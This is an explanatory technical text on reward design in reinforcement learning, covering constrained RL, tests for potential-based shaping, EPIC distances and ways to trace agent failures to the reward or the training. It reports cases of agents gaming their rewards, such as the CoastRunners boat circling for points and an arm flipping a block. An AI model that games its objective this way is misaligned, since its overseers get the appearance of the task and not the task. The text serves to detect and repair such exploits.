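Designers often know how frequently they would tolerate an event, but not what penalty would produce that frequency. Constrained reinforcement learning lets them specify the frequency directly. The agent maximizes its main reward subject to limits, such as spending at most 1% of its steps in lava. Each limit has an adjustable penalty, called a Lagrange multiplier (λ), instead of a fixed one.

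Let J_R be the expected return from the main reward, J_k the expected frequency of event k, and d_k its limit. The method looks for a policy and a set of multipliers that balance

J_R − λ₁(J₁ − d₁) − λ₂(J₂ − d₂) − …

The policy tries to make this quantity large, and the multipliers, which can't go below zero, change so as to make it small. In practice, training repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts with its current policy, and the program records its rewards and every event that has a limit.
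2. An ordinary learning algorithm improves the policy, using the main reward minus λ_k for each occurrence of event k.
3. The program measures how often each event happened in recent experience.
4. It changes each multiplier to max(0, λ_k + η(measured frequency − d_k)), where η sets the size of the change.

For example, suppose the agent may spend at most 1% of its steps in lava, and η is 10. If it spends 8% of its steps there, λ rises by 0.7. At 3%, λ rises by another 0.2, and at 0.5% it falls by 0.05. The penalty increases only while the agent is over the limit.

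This makes a learning trap less likely to last. An agent that stands still on safe ground spends no time in lava, so λ falls by 0.1 at each update until it reaches zero. In the earlier example with R = 10 and E = 1, removing the crash penalty lowers the break-even success probability to 0.10, so even an unskilled agent gains by trying again. Under a fixed penalty, the break-even point stays the same however long the agent has gone without crashing.

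Roy and colleagues defined every limit by a yes-or-no event, so a designer only has to choose a percentage. They tested the three requirements above, plus limits on speed and jumping. When they applied one limit at a time, the agent met it and still learned to reach the goal, and they did not have to search for penalty weights.

With all five at once, the agent met the limits but failed the main task completely. It had learned a trivial behaviour that was hard to leave without breaking some limit, which would have raised the penalties again. The researchers solved this by also requiring the agent to reach its goal in at least 99% of episodes. Doing nothing now broke that requirement, and the agent learned to do the task within all the limits.

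Learning was faster still when the multiplier for the success requirement could also increase the weight of the main reward. That reward included a term for progress, which guided the agent before its first success. In a much larger game world, an agent trained this way with four limits and an 80% success requirement also learned the task, but it needed up to 50 million steps.

A limit that the agent can't meet causes a different problem. For 7.5 million steps, Roy and colleagues required an agent never to touch the ground, then replaced this with a limit it could meet. By then, the penalty's multiplier had grown so large that training broke down. They avoided this by rescaling the multipliers so that they and the main reward's weight always added up to 1.

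In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and self driving cars*, Brodeur describes a further weakness, which he found when applying the method to vehicles in video games. The vehicles had to stay on a path and keep to a target speed. After a few hours of training, they turned round at the start and drove away at the target speed until the episode ended. This met every limit because the program measured only their sideways distance from the path. Brodeur fixed the problem by adding a limit that required progress along the path.

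A limit on the share of steps spent in lava can also reward loitering. Suppose the limit is 1% and the only route to a goal takes 100 steps, two of them in lava. An agent that spends another 100 steps on safe ground cuts its share from 2% to 1% but touches just as much lava. Discounting discourages this because it reduces the value of reaching the goal later. Limiting the number of lava steps per episode instead would remove the incentive.

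Under a limit on crashes, the optimal policy can include inaction. Suppose crashes may occur in at most 5% of episodes, and 20% of the agent's attempts end in a crash. If an attempt is worth making without a crash penalty, the agent does best to try in a quarter of the episodes and stand still in the rest. With R = 10 and E = 1, a multiplier of 35 produces this balance, because it makes the break-even success probability equal to the agent's own, 0.80. The agent can try more often as it improves, and once it crashes in only 5% of attempts, it can try every time.

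The method is now used beyond small experiments. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, lists uses that include fairness across 100 subgroups and safety thresholds for language models.

### When doing nothing is the right answer

A penalty may measure something the designer really wants to avoid. If it is part of the base reward and the agent can't do the task well enough to outweigh it, standing still is not a shaping exploit, because the agent gives up no base reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, point out that people make the same choice when they refuse to drive in severe weather.

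Knox and colleagues used this idea to examine published reward functions for self-driving cars. For each one they worked out the risk of crashing at which driving and staying parked earn the same return, which is another way of stating the break-even success probability. Nine functions gave enough detail. Seven of them preferred a trip that ends in a crash halfway to leaving the car parked. Even the most cautious would have preferred driving to staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

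An obvious defence of these low penalties is that a realistic one would leave the car in what Knox and colleagues call a "conservative local optimum of not moving". Rearranging the break-even formula shows how serious the problem is. If a designer wants the car to drive only when it succeeds with probability p, the crash penalty must be

C = (pR − E) ÷ (1 − p).

With R = 10 and E = 1, the penalty must be 8,990 to set the acceptable crash rate at one in a thousand trips. An untrained agent that crashes on half its trips will lose about 4,500 per trip on average, and it will soon stop driving.

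Knox and colleagues reply that this is a problem with training and shouldn't change the definition of the task. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or using a separate, temporary shaping term that keeps the collision penalty low at first and raises it to its true value as the car improves.

This reply works only if the reward also includes a value for completing the task. In the crowd example, standing still scored better than walking 20 metres because the energy reward gave no value to arriving. Without discounting, a designer who wants the pedestrians to cross has to value arriving at more than 67.1 − 44.6, or about 22.5 joules per kilogram. The driving example already includes a value of 10 for arriving, so a car that succeeds on 99% of its trips is right to stay parked when the designer requires 99.9%. Lowering the penalty would make the car drive,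 but it would crash ten times as often as the designer allowed.

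## Checking a reward function for exploits before training

A designer can find many exploits by adding up the rewards for different behaviours. Whether an exploit has a higher return than the intended behaviour depends on the reward function, the discount factor and the rules of the environment, all of which are set before training begins. For example, Knox and colleagues added up the rewards for two imagined trips and found that most of the driving reward functions they tested ranked a crash above staying parked. Algebra can show whether a shaping term is potential-based. If it isn't, calculating the returns of particular behaviours can show whether it does any harm.

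### One equation for each transition

To test a shaping term F, the designer looks for a potential Φ that satisfies

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′)

for every transition the agent can make, with Φ = 0 at terminal states. The designer already knows F, so the unknowns are the potentials, one for each state, and each transition gives one linear equation. If some set of potentials satisfies them all, F is potential-based and leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

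For example, an agent walks one way round a ring of three rooms, from A to B to C and back to A. From C it can also leave through an exit to the goal, which ends the episode. The designer pays a bonus of 1 for moving from A to B, to get the agent started. With γ = 0.9, the equations are:

- A to B: 0.9Φ(B) − Φ(A) = 1
- B to C: 0.9Φ(C) − Φ(B) = 0
- C to A: 0.9Φ(A) − Φ(C) = 0
- C to goal: 0 − Φ(C) = 0

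The last equation gives Φ(C) = 0. The two before it then give Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 0, so the first becomes 0 = 1. No potential satisfies all the equations, so the bonus is not potential-based.

The designer can still measure how much of the bonus a potential could account for. The table uses the potentials that minimize the sum of squared errors, Φ(A) = −0.50, Φ(B) = 0.20 and Φ(C) = −0.10.

| Move | Bonus | Best potential-based fit | Remainder |
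|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| B to C | 0 | −0.29 | 0.29 |
| C to A | 0 | −0.35 | 0.35 |
| C to goal | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The remainder is the non-potential part of the bonus. It rewards every move around the ring and penalizes leaving, although the designer wrote a bonus only for setting off. Starting from A, an agent that circles forever collects 3.69 in bonuses, and one that leaves when it first reaches C collects 1. The fitted part contributes 0.50 to both totals, so the whole difference of 2.69 comes from the remainder.

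When a move has a random outcome, only the average reward across outcomes affects the expected return. Skalse and colleagues therefore count changes that preserve this average as harmless, provided the probabilities are known. Suppose an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, and a shaping term gives 1 for the first room and −1 for the second. The term may not satisfy the potential-shaping equation for either outcome, but it averages zero and doesn't affect the best behaviour. If the odds change to 60:40 in favour of the first room, the term averages 0.2 and may no longer be harmless.

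### Loops and the discount factor

With γ = 1, adding up the equations around a loop cancels every potential, so the shaping rewards around every loop must add up to zero. In the ring they add up to 1, so the bonus fails the test.

Checking loops is enough only if the agent can get back from wherever it goes. If it can't, any two routes between the same two states must also give the same total shaping reward. The same applies to any two routes from one state to the end of the episode, even if they end in different terminal states, because all terminal states have a potential of zero.

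With γ below 1, a single loop can't reveal anything. A loop of k steps that starts and ends at s must have the discounted total

γ^kΦ(s) − Φ(s) = −(1 − γ^k)Φ(s),

and some value of Φ(s) makes this equal to any number at all. Without the exit, the ring's first three equations have the solution Φ(A) = −3.69, Φ(B) = −2.99 and Φ(C) = −3.32, so the same bonus would be potential-based. That makes sense, because an agent with no exit has only one possible behaviour and the bonus can't change it.

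From C, the agent earns 3.32 in bonuses by circling for ever and 0 by taking the exit. Under a potential-based term, every path from C that ends in a terminal state or goes on for ever would earn the same total, −Φ(C). Two such paths from the same state with different totals therefore prove that a term is not potential-based. The bonus would pass this test if taking the exit also earned 3.32.

Comparing unfinished paths takes more care because, with discounting, two finite paths need to have the same total only if they share a starting state, a final state and a length (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022, *Calculus on MDPs*). The paper also describes a local version of the test, which compares "diamonds", or pairs of two-step paths between the same states, such as up then right and right then up on a grid. If the agent can complete any two moves from the same state into a diamond, checking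 all the diamonds is enough.

A goal that ends the episode usually breaks that condition, because an agent beside the goal can step into it or away from it, and after stepping away it can't reach the goal in one move. If the agent receives 0.1 for every step on a grid where it always has to move, both halves of every diamond give the same total reward. This reward therefore passes the local test, even though it can make it worthwhile for the agent never to finish. The local test would also miss the bonus in the ring of rooms, which contains no diamonds.

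### Splitting off the potential-based part

Jenner and colleagues developed their tests by treating rewards as slopes between states. Potential-based shaping then corresponds to the gradient, or slope, of a single potential function. Just as the work done against gravity on a walk depends only on the starting and ending heights, the total shaping reward along a path depends on the potentials at its two ends. Discounting makes it depend on the path's length as well.

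They prove that any reward function on a finite set of states splits in exactly one way into a potential-based part and a remainder with zero divergence. Zero divergence means that at every state,

sum of rewards on moves out = γ × sum of rewards on moves in,

with each move multiplied by a weight that the designer chooses. In the ring, the remainder on the move out of A is 0.32, which is 0.9 times the 0.35 on the move into A. This is the same kind of split as the table above, because the zero-divergence remainder is also the smallest in terms of squared size. Adding potential-based shaping to a reward doesn't change its remainder, so a designer can compare the remainders of the base and total rewards.

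Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, remove the potential-based part by averaging instead of solving equations. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s by a random action and landing in a random state, and let m̄ be the average of m over all states. The canonical form of a reward R is

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄.

Suppose the designer adds a potential-based term with potential Φ, and the average potential is Φ̄. Then R rises by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and m(s) rises by γΦ̄ − Φ(s). Substituting these changes into the formula gives

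[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ[γΦ̄ − Φ(s′)] − [γΦ̄ − Φ(s)] − γ[γΦ̄ − Φ̄] = 0,

so the canonical form stays the same.

EPIC calculates the correlation ρ between the canonical forms of two rewards over a sample of transitions and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for exactly opposite rewards. EPIC needs a reference reward that the designer trusts. This is a serious limitation for learned rewards, but a designer who adds shaping to a known base reward already has a trusted reference.

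Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a simulated point that moves along a line. Two reward functions that differed only by shaping had an EPIC distance below 0.001. A quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training agents on the rewards would have taken about four hours.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the EPIC distance, which is correct only for tasks that never end. If an episode can end, the designer has to include the finished state in the calculation as a state that repeats forever with no reward. Otherwise, the distance is zero even when the added constant makes agents delay or hasten the end of an episode.

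### Large state spaces

Solving the equations exactly requires a list of states. The lava grid has 81 cells and four headings, so a fixed map has at most 324 unknown potentials, which a computer can find immediately. A robot described by ten measurements, each rounded to one of ten values, has ten billion possible states. Jenner and colleagues extend their theory to infinite state spaces, but the sums become integrals that a designer would have to approximate.

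One way around this is to train a neural network to represent Φ and see how well it fits. Gleave and colleagues tried this using a measure that searches for the potential bringing two rewards closest together. The full set of comparisons took over eight hours, and the measure gave a distance of 0.58 for a pair of equivalent rewards on the simulated line, when the correct distance was zero. A poor fit may therefore mean only that the search failed. Two complete paths with different shaping totals are much better evidence that a term is not potential-based, and a designer can often find them by hand.

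EPIC works from samples, so it can miss rewards in places the samples rarely include. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to demonstrate this. It matched the true reward of a small maze except near one spot, far from the agent and behind a wall, where the reward was higher than at the goal.

| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert's moves | Distance, mixture of both | True return after training |
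|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.2 |
| Learned by regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage measured as closer to the true reward than a learned reward that trained agents almost perfectly, whether the comparison used only random moves or only an expert's moves. Only a mixture of the two revealed the problem, because the expert's moves took the agent past the wall and the random moves took it off the route to the goal. A shaping exploit may also be in a place that neither a beginner nor an expert visits much.

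The averages in EPIC include moves that the agent can't make, such as jumping from one room to a distant one. Gleave and colleagues included them because a later environment might allow different moves. Jenner and colleagues object that including them can produce unreasonably large distances between reward functions, and their own split uses only moves that may be possible. For learned rewards, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that such moves lie outside the training data, so the reward values for them are inaccurate.

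*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) shows that some potential-based shaping can remain in the canonical form. The remainder is γ times the difference between the average potentials of two sets of sampled states, which is zero if both sets come from the same distribution. A designer who expects a canonical form of exactly zero could mistake this remainder for a non-potential term.

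A small EPIC distance also guarantees less than it seems to. Gleave and colleagues prove that if R_A and R_B are two rewards, the return lost under R_A by following the best policy for R_B is at most

16K × ‖R_A‖ × distance ÷ (1 − γ),

where ‖R_A‖ measures the typical size of the rewards and K grows when the sample covers the agent's behaviour poorly. With 81 cells, four moves and a uniform sample, K can be as high as 26,244. At γ = 0.99 the distance is then multiplied by about 42 million times the size of the rewards. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure built like EPIC is sound, which means that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. The two results are compatible, because individual rewards can be large even when the returns of all policies are close together.

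### Pricing behaviours and solving a small model

Because a term that fails the formal tests may still be harmless, the designer also has to compare returns. The simplest way to start is to go through the positive terms in the reward and ask how the agent could earn each one again. It might step back and forward, leave the area where a penalty applies, switch targets, or undo and redo an action. The designer then compares the return from repeating each loop forever with the return from finishing from the same state, both near the goal and far from it.

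Doing nothing and ending the episode immediately are easier to check than loops, which the designer has to think of first. The designer adds up all the rewards and penalties for each strategy until the episode ends or time runs out. A skilled agent's successful attempt should score higher than both. If a beginner's typical attempt doesn't, the agent may learn to do nothing or quit early instead of learning the task.

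These calculations should use the same discount factor and time limit as training. Suppose a car earns 0.05 per step for progress and receives a penalty of 12 for crashing on step 200. Without discounting, the trip returns 10 − 12 = −2, so staying parked, which returns 0, is better. With γ = 0.99, the progress is worth 4.3 and the crash penalty shrinks to 1.6, so the trip returns 2.7. Knox and colleagues calculated their returns without discounting, but nearly all the papers they reviewed used discounting in training. Their audit may therefore understate how attractive a late crash was to the trained agents.

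Listing behaviours covers only those that somebody thinks of. The agents on the lava grid found a loop worth almost twice as much as the obvious one. A small model of the task avoids this problem, because a computer can find its best policy exactly:

1. The designer builds a version with few states but keeps every reward term, every way for the episode to end and the discount factor.
2. The program gives every state an estimated value of zero.
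3. It replaces each estimate with the highest available value of reward + γ × (estimate for the next state), and repeats this until the estimates stop changing.
4. The designer does this once with the base reward and once with the total reward, then compares the base returns of the two resulting policies.

In the ring of rooms, suppose reaching the goal gives a base reward of 3. The agent leaves at C under the base reward but circles forever under the total reward, because the future bonuses from C are worth 3.32. If the goal gives 4, the agent leaves under both rewards. The bonus fails the linear test either way, but it creates an exploit only when the goal gives 3.

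The small model has to keep whatever makes the exploit possible. A model of the image-navigation task without the robot's heading would not have revealed the loop of turning towards the goal and walking out again. Random errors can matter too. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards on a 3×3 grid that had the same best policy when every move worked. When the agent could slip, one of the rewards made it worth taking a detour, with a penalty of 1, to avoid the risk of a fall with a penalty of 4. A designer can also make moves fail as often as a beginner's would, to help reveal learning traps that a perfectly skilled agent would never meet.

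### An audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into eight sanity checks and applied them to 19 papers on self-driving cars. They studied ten of the papers in detail, usually by writing to the researchers who designed the rewards. Failing any of the first four checks reveals a flaw in the reward, while failing any of the last four is a warning sign.

| Problem to look for | Finding or example |
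|---|---|
| Shaping without a guarantee that it is safe | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preferences that people would reject | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash halfway to staying parked |
| The wrong tolerance for risk | All 9 rewards accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager would cause |
| Loopholes that an agent can learn | No catastrophic ones, but one car kept to the centre of the track when a better line existed |
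| Missing outcomes | For example, a reward for progress that ignores passengers' comfort |
| Outcomes counted twice | For example, penalties for both collisions and repair costs |
| Tuning the reward by trial and error | All 8 research groups that described their process did this |
| An incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 papers left out part of the reward, discount factor, ending conditions or step length |

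Several of the shaping terms reward habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying in lane or steering straight. Knox and colleagues note that it is often easy to think of situations where these habits are wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten papers they studied in detail clearly used shaping, but none of the eight separated it from the base reward. A reader would have to decide which terms defined the task before applying the linear test.

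The lack of catastrophic loopholes is only weak evidence that a reward is safe. Knox and colleagues suggest that designers would have noticed such loopholes during trial and error and adjusted the reward to remove them. Those adjustments fit the reward to one algorithm and one length of training. They suspect that designers often train for longer once they have settled on a reward, which can expose exploits that shorter trials missed. The image-navigation exploit appeared only after about 300 million steps.

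*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also covers self-driving cars, found no comprehensive way to validate a reward function apart from these eight checks. It argues that some of them are impractical to do by hand, because nobody can work through every traffic situation to see whether a reward encourages something undesirable. It suggests that programs that search for critical traffic scenarios could be a first step towards automatic checks.

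### Comparing the reward's ranking with a person's

People find it hard to give a drive a numerical score, but they can often say which of two drives is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use this to measure how well a reward function matches a person's judgement. A person ranks a set of trajectories, which are records of complete attempts at the task, and the program ranks the same set by return. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

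(P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X counts the pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y the pairs that only the person ties. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In one driving example, a successful drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash costs 50. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, although a person would probably prefer to leave the car parked. If so, the two rankings of these four options agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, for a rank correlation of (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67.

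The score counts every pair equally, so it can be high even when the reward favors an exploit. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs. If the only mistake is that the reward ranks an exploit just above the best honest attempt, the score is 64 ÷ 66, or 0.97, but an agent trained on that reward would still learn to prefer the exploit. The designer should look at the pairs that disagree as well as the score. The set of trajectories also has to include suspected exploits, such as looping, standing still and crashing immediately. Otherwise, the rankings may agree perfectly even if the reward can be exploited.

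All the trajectories in a comparison should start from the same state or the same distribution of states. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only under this condition. Suppose the potential is the negative of the distance to the goal. An attempt that starts 10 metres away receives 10 in shaping reward, and one that starts 2 metres away receives 2. If the goal pays less than 8, a failure from the far start outranks a success from the near one, even though the shaping is harmless. Gleave and colleagues had the same problem when they correlated the returns of whole episodes with varying starting states. This method gave a distance of 0.56 between the two equivalent rewards that EPIC matched almost exactly.

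Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on a task called Hungry-Thirsty, a 4×4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as much time as possible not hungry. If it doesn't eat on one step, it is hungry on the next, and it can't eat while thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function gives a value to each combination of hunger and thirst.

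The task looks easy, but in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth and colleagues found that experienced practitioners struggled to write good rewards for it. They studied how designers tune rewards by watching an agent train, and found that the resulting rewards can overfit to the algorithm used for testing or specify the wrong task. Some participants scored each state by how good it looked at that moment, without considering how the scores would add up.

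A reward function can rank states in an order that seems sensible and still give an agent more for staying hungry than for eating. Suppose the food and water are in opposite corners, and the designer gives 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.8 for being only hungry and 0 for being thirsty. An agent that stays at the food eats for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, then needs about 13 steps to fetch water and return. By a rough calculation, it averages at most about 0.68 per step. An agent that stays at the water, always hungry, and drinks whenever it gets thirsty averages about 0.73.

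Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for this task. Most of the functions came from Booth and colleagues' study or were rescaled versions of functions in it. Every participant saw a ranking of 12 trajectories that was presented as an expert's but was calculated from the time spent not hungry. Each participant chose both with and without the coefficient's help.

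| | Reward functions only | With the coefficient | With the coefficient and a chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the reward that trained better agents | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Reported workload (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |

Without the coefficient, 55% of participants chose no better than chance. Three participants made perfect choices without any help. One participant complained that it was hard to "just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Some participants who had only the score wanted to know which trajectories caused the disagreement, and the chart showed this.

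The study had few participants and covered one small task. Its ranking came from the same measure that decided which agents were better. A real expert's ranking would contain mistakes, and the study didn't count the time needed to produce one. The participants also chose between finished reward functions instead of writing their own. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the method to adjusting rewards and to learning them from people's preferences.

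## Tracing a failure to the shaping term, the base reward or the training

Checks before training cover only the behaviours a designer thinks of or a small model can reproduce. Once a trained agent misbehaves, the designer can examine that specific behaviour and work out whether it earns more reward than doing the task. The right repair depends on the answer, because longer training won't remove an exploit that already earns the highest return, and rewriting a shaping term won't help if the base reward favours the wrong outcome.

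### Comparing the agent with a reference behaviour

The diagnosis compares what the agent does with a reference behaviour, meaning one that does the task as the designer intended. It takes four steps:

1. The designer records the base reward and every shaping term separately on each step, before the program rescales or clips them.
2. The designer runs the agent and the reference from the same starting states. The agent should choose its actions as it did in training, including any randomness.
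3. A program adds up each term using the discount factor and time limit from training. If the learning algorithm counts reward expected after the time limit, both behaviours should run past it until discounting makes the rest negligible.
4. The designer compares the two base returns and then the two total returns.

Randomness in an agent's actions can break a loop. Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that agents trained without shaping on the lava grid ran out of time in 22% of episodes when they acted with their usual randomness, but in 38% when they always took their highest-rated action.

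| Observed behaviour compared with the reference | What is at fault | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Higher base return | The base reward | The definition of the task |
| Lower base return, higher total return | The shaping term | The form or size of the added rewards |
| Lower base return, lower total return | The training | Exploration, length of training or starting policy |

In the earlier example, the goal is worth 10 and is 50 steps away, γ = 0.99, and each lap of a four-step loop earns a bonus of 0.5.

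| Behaviour | Base return | Shaping return | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 6.1 | 0 | 6.1 |
| Loop for ever | 0 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| Stand still for ever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent loops, the shaping term is at fault. If it stands still, training has failed, because going to the goal would earn more reward with or without the bonus. But that diagnosis applies only to the behaviour observed. The bonus is just as dangerous in either case, and an agent that stands still today may start looping once its training improves.

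The reference also has to perform well. Suppose the bonus is 0.1, so looping earns 2.5, and the reference wanders for 150 steps before reaching the goal, so it earns only 2.2. Comparing the two would lead us to wrongly blame the shaping term, because going straight to the goal earns 6.1 and a well-trained agent would do that.

A higher base return can also mean that the agent has found a better way to do the task. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised experts and proved pivotal in the game. They place such discoveries on the same spectrum as exploits and say there is no objective way to separate them. The table is therefore useful only after a person has decided that the behaviour is unwanted.

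### Mixed cases

If the observed behaviour has a higher base return than the reference but a lower total return, the base reward is at fault and the shaping term has been compensating for it. Training has also failed to find the behaviour that the total reward favours. Removing the shaping term would make the problem worse, because the observed behaviour would then earn more reward than the reference.

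If two behaviours tie, as dithering and racing do in the gridworld boat race, the reward doesn't distinguish them. The designer has to add something to the base reward to tell them apart.

Identifying a learning trap requires a third score, taken from a beginner's attempts at the task. The agent scores lower than a skilled reference on both total return and base return, which the table lists as a training failure. But if the agent scores higher than the beginner on total return and not on base return, the shaping term is holding it back, and lowering a penalty may work better than training for longer.

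Several shaping terms can also jointly cause an exploit. Suppose an exploit gives up 4 in base return and gains 3 from each of two shaping terms. Its total advantage is 2, and removing either term would end it. If it gains 5 from each, removing one term still leaves an advantage of 1. A designer who removes the terms one at a time would see the exploit persist each time and might wrongly conclude that neither term is responsible. The separate records of each term's contribution prevent this mistake.

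### When no reference behaviour exists

If nobody knows how to do the task well, the agent's own history may contain a reference. Even a poor agent sometimes succeeds by luck, and the designer can score those episodes. An earlier version of the agent may also have done better, as with the image-navigation agent whose training reward rose while its success rate fell. Chance events in the environment may have helped a lucky episode, so averaging the score over several replays of the same actions is fairer.

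A designer can also write a program that does the task using information the agent lacks, such as a complete map. The program's score shows what the reward favours, but not what the agent could have achieved. An agent that sees only a small square of the grid can't take the shortest route to an opening it hasn't seen, so it may score lower than the program on both returns even if its training worked perfectly.

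Another option is to calculate an upper limit on the total return of any successful attempt. In the example above, if the goal is at least 50 steps away and no honest attempt could collect more than 1 in shaping reward, a successful attempt earns at most 7.1. An agent that earns 12.3 without finishing must be exploiting the reward, even if nobody has ever seen a success. A score below the limit is inconclusive, because the best possible attempt may earn much less than the limit.

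### Experiments that test the verdict

The scores show which behaviour the reward favours, but they don't prove that this preference caused the failure. To test that, the designer should change something and train again.

If the agent stops misbehaving when it trains without a shaping term, the failure depended on that term. The term may have made the exploit optimal, or it may only have made the task harder to learn. Replacing the term with a potential-based version of the same signal helps to separate these explanations, because the agent still gets the guidance, but the optimal policies are those of the base reward. If the failure persists, the form of the term wasn't the whole problem.

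Removing a term can also appear to fix a failure by chance. If a failure occurs in 30% of training runs, three new runs will all avoid it about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34) even if the change did nothing. It takes nine runs without the failure to bring that probability below 5%.

**Sweeping the weight.** Multiply the shaping term by a weight w. The scores predict the weight at which the exploit starts to win:

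w = (base return given up) ÷ (extra shaping return gained).

For the loop, this weight is 6.1 ÷ 12.3, or about 0.5, which corresponds to a bonus of 0.25. If new agents finish below that weight and loop above it, the result strongly supports the conclusion that the shaping term caused the failure. Looping is not optimal at a weight of 0.2, so if agents still loop there, the designer should look for a learning trap. A sweep can't identify the cause of every failure, because the weight also changes how quickly agents learn and which states they explore.

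Wang and colleagues report a sweep that points to different causes of failure in two versions of DoorKey, a task in which the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on the other side. They added an exploration bonus and trained ten agents at each bonus weight.

| Weight of the bonus | Success in the 5×5 room | Success in the 8×8 room |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 99.8% | 2.3% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.9% |
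| 0.1 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

In the small room, agents fail only when the bonus has a high weight, so the bonus is responsible. In the large room, they fail at every weight and even without the bonus. A designer who tested only the large room at a weight of 0.1 might have wrongly blamed the bonus.

The designer can train an agent to copy the reference behaviour and then continue training on the total reward. If the agent leaves the reference behaviour and its total return rises, the reward favours something else, and the agent's base return shows whether the shaping term is responsible. If its total return falls, training is unstable. The crowd simulation described earlier was effectively a test of this kind, since skilled walkers soon stood still when training continued on energy use alone.

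If the agent stays with the reference, its original problem was probably reaching it. The reward could still be unsafe, because an exploit with a higher return may exist that small changes from the reference don't reach, or that takes hundreds of millions of steps to find. Many algorithms also rely on learned estimates of future reward. The designer should fit these estimates to the reference before letting the policy change, because bad estimates alone can drive the agent away from a good policy.

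### CoastRunners and the missing finish line

The boat race in the gridworld experiments simplifies a case from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a video game in which most people try to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The agent's reward was the game's score. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing.

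The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored more than it could have by completing the course normally. Its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

The difficulty appears at the first step of the procedure, because there is only one reward term to record. If the score is the base reward, circling earns a higher base return than finishing, so the base reward is at fault. OpenAI's account supports this reading, since OpenAI describes the case as a misspecified reward function and added nothing to the score to help the agent learn.

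Krakovna and colleagues instead describe the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. On this reading, the real task is to finish the race, and the game's designers placed targets along the route to guide players round it. The agent gave up the race to collect repeatable bonuses. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* reports that the agent was rewarded both for collecting items and for winning. If that were right, winning would have had its own reward term, and the points for targets would clearly count as shaping. But OpenAI's first-hand account mentions no separate reward for winning.

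Tracing the failure to the base reward fits the agent that OpenAI trained. A shaping exploit has to earn less base reward than doing the task, but if the points for targets count as shaping, there is no base reward left to compare. Tracing the failure to shaping would fit a different reward function that OpenAI could have written, one that rewarded finishing and added points for targets.

The choice affects the repair. Removing the targets from the reward would have left the agent with nothing to learn from. As in the gridworld version, making the target points potential-based would not have helped without a base reward for the race. Assuming the human players finished their races, and ignoring discounting, a reward for finishing would have to exceed roughly 20% of their average score to make a typical human race worth more than the agent's circling. Even then, an agent might do better by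 circling for most of the race and finishing late.

A second well-known case has the same ambiguity. A simulated robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues use the case to show how hard it is to specify the final outcome of a task. According to a reply in the comments on the copy of *Specification gaming* on the online forum LessWrong, the height reward was itself a shaping reward for grasping the block. If so, the fault lies in the shaping term rather than the definition of the task.

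### Loops that potential-based shaping could not have made optimal

Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid experiments include failures that a designer could easily misdiagnose. In the wall task, they reduced the agent's view from 7×7 to 5×5 and trained ten agents with a potential based on the shortest path to the goal. Three agents never learned. Almost all their training episodes timed out, and they looped in every test episode when they always took their highest-rated action. The other seven did well, as did all ten agents with the larger view.

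In the failed runs, an episode that reached the goal had a higher discounted return than one that timed out. Without the discount, the order reverses, which makes the shaping term look like the cause of the failure.

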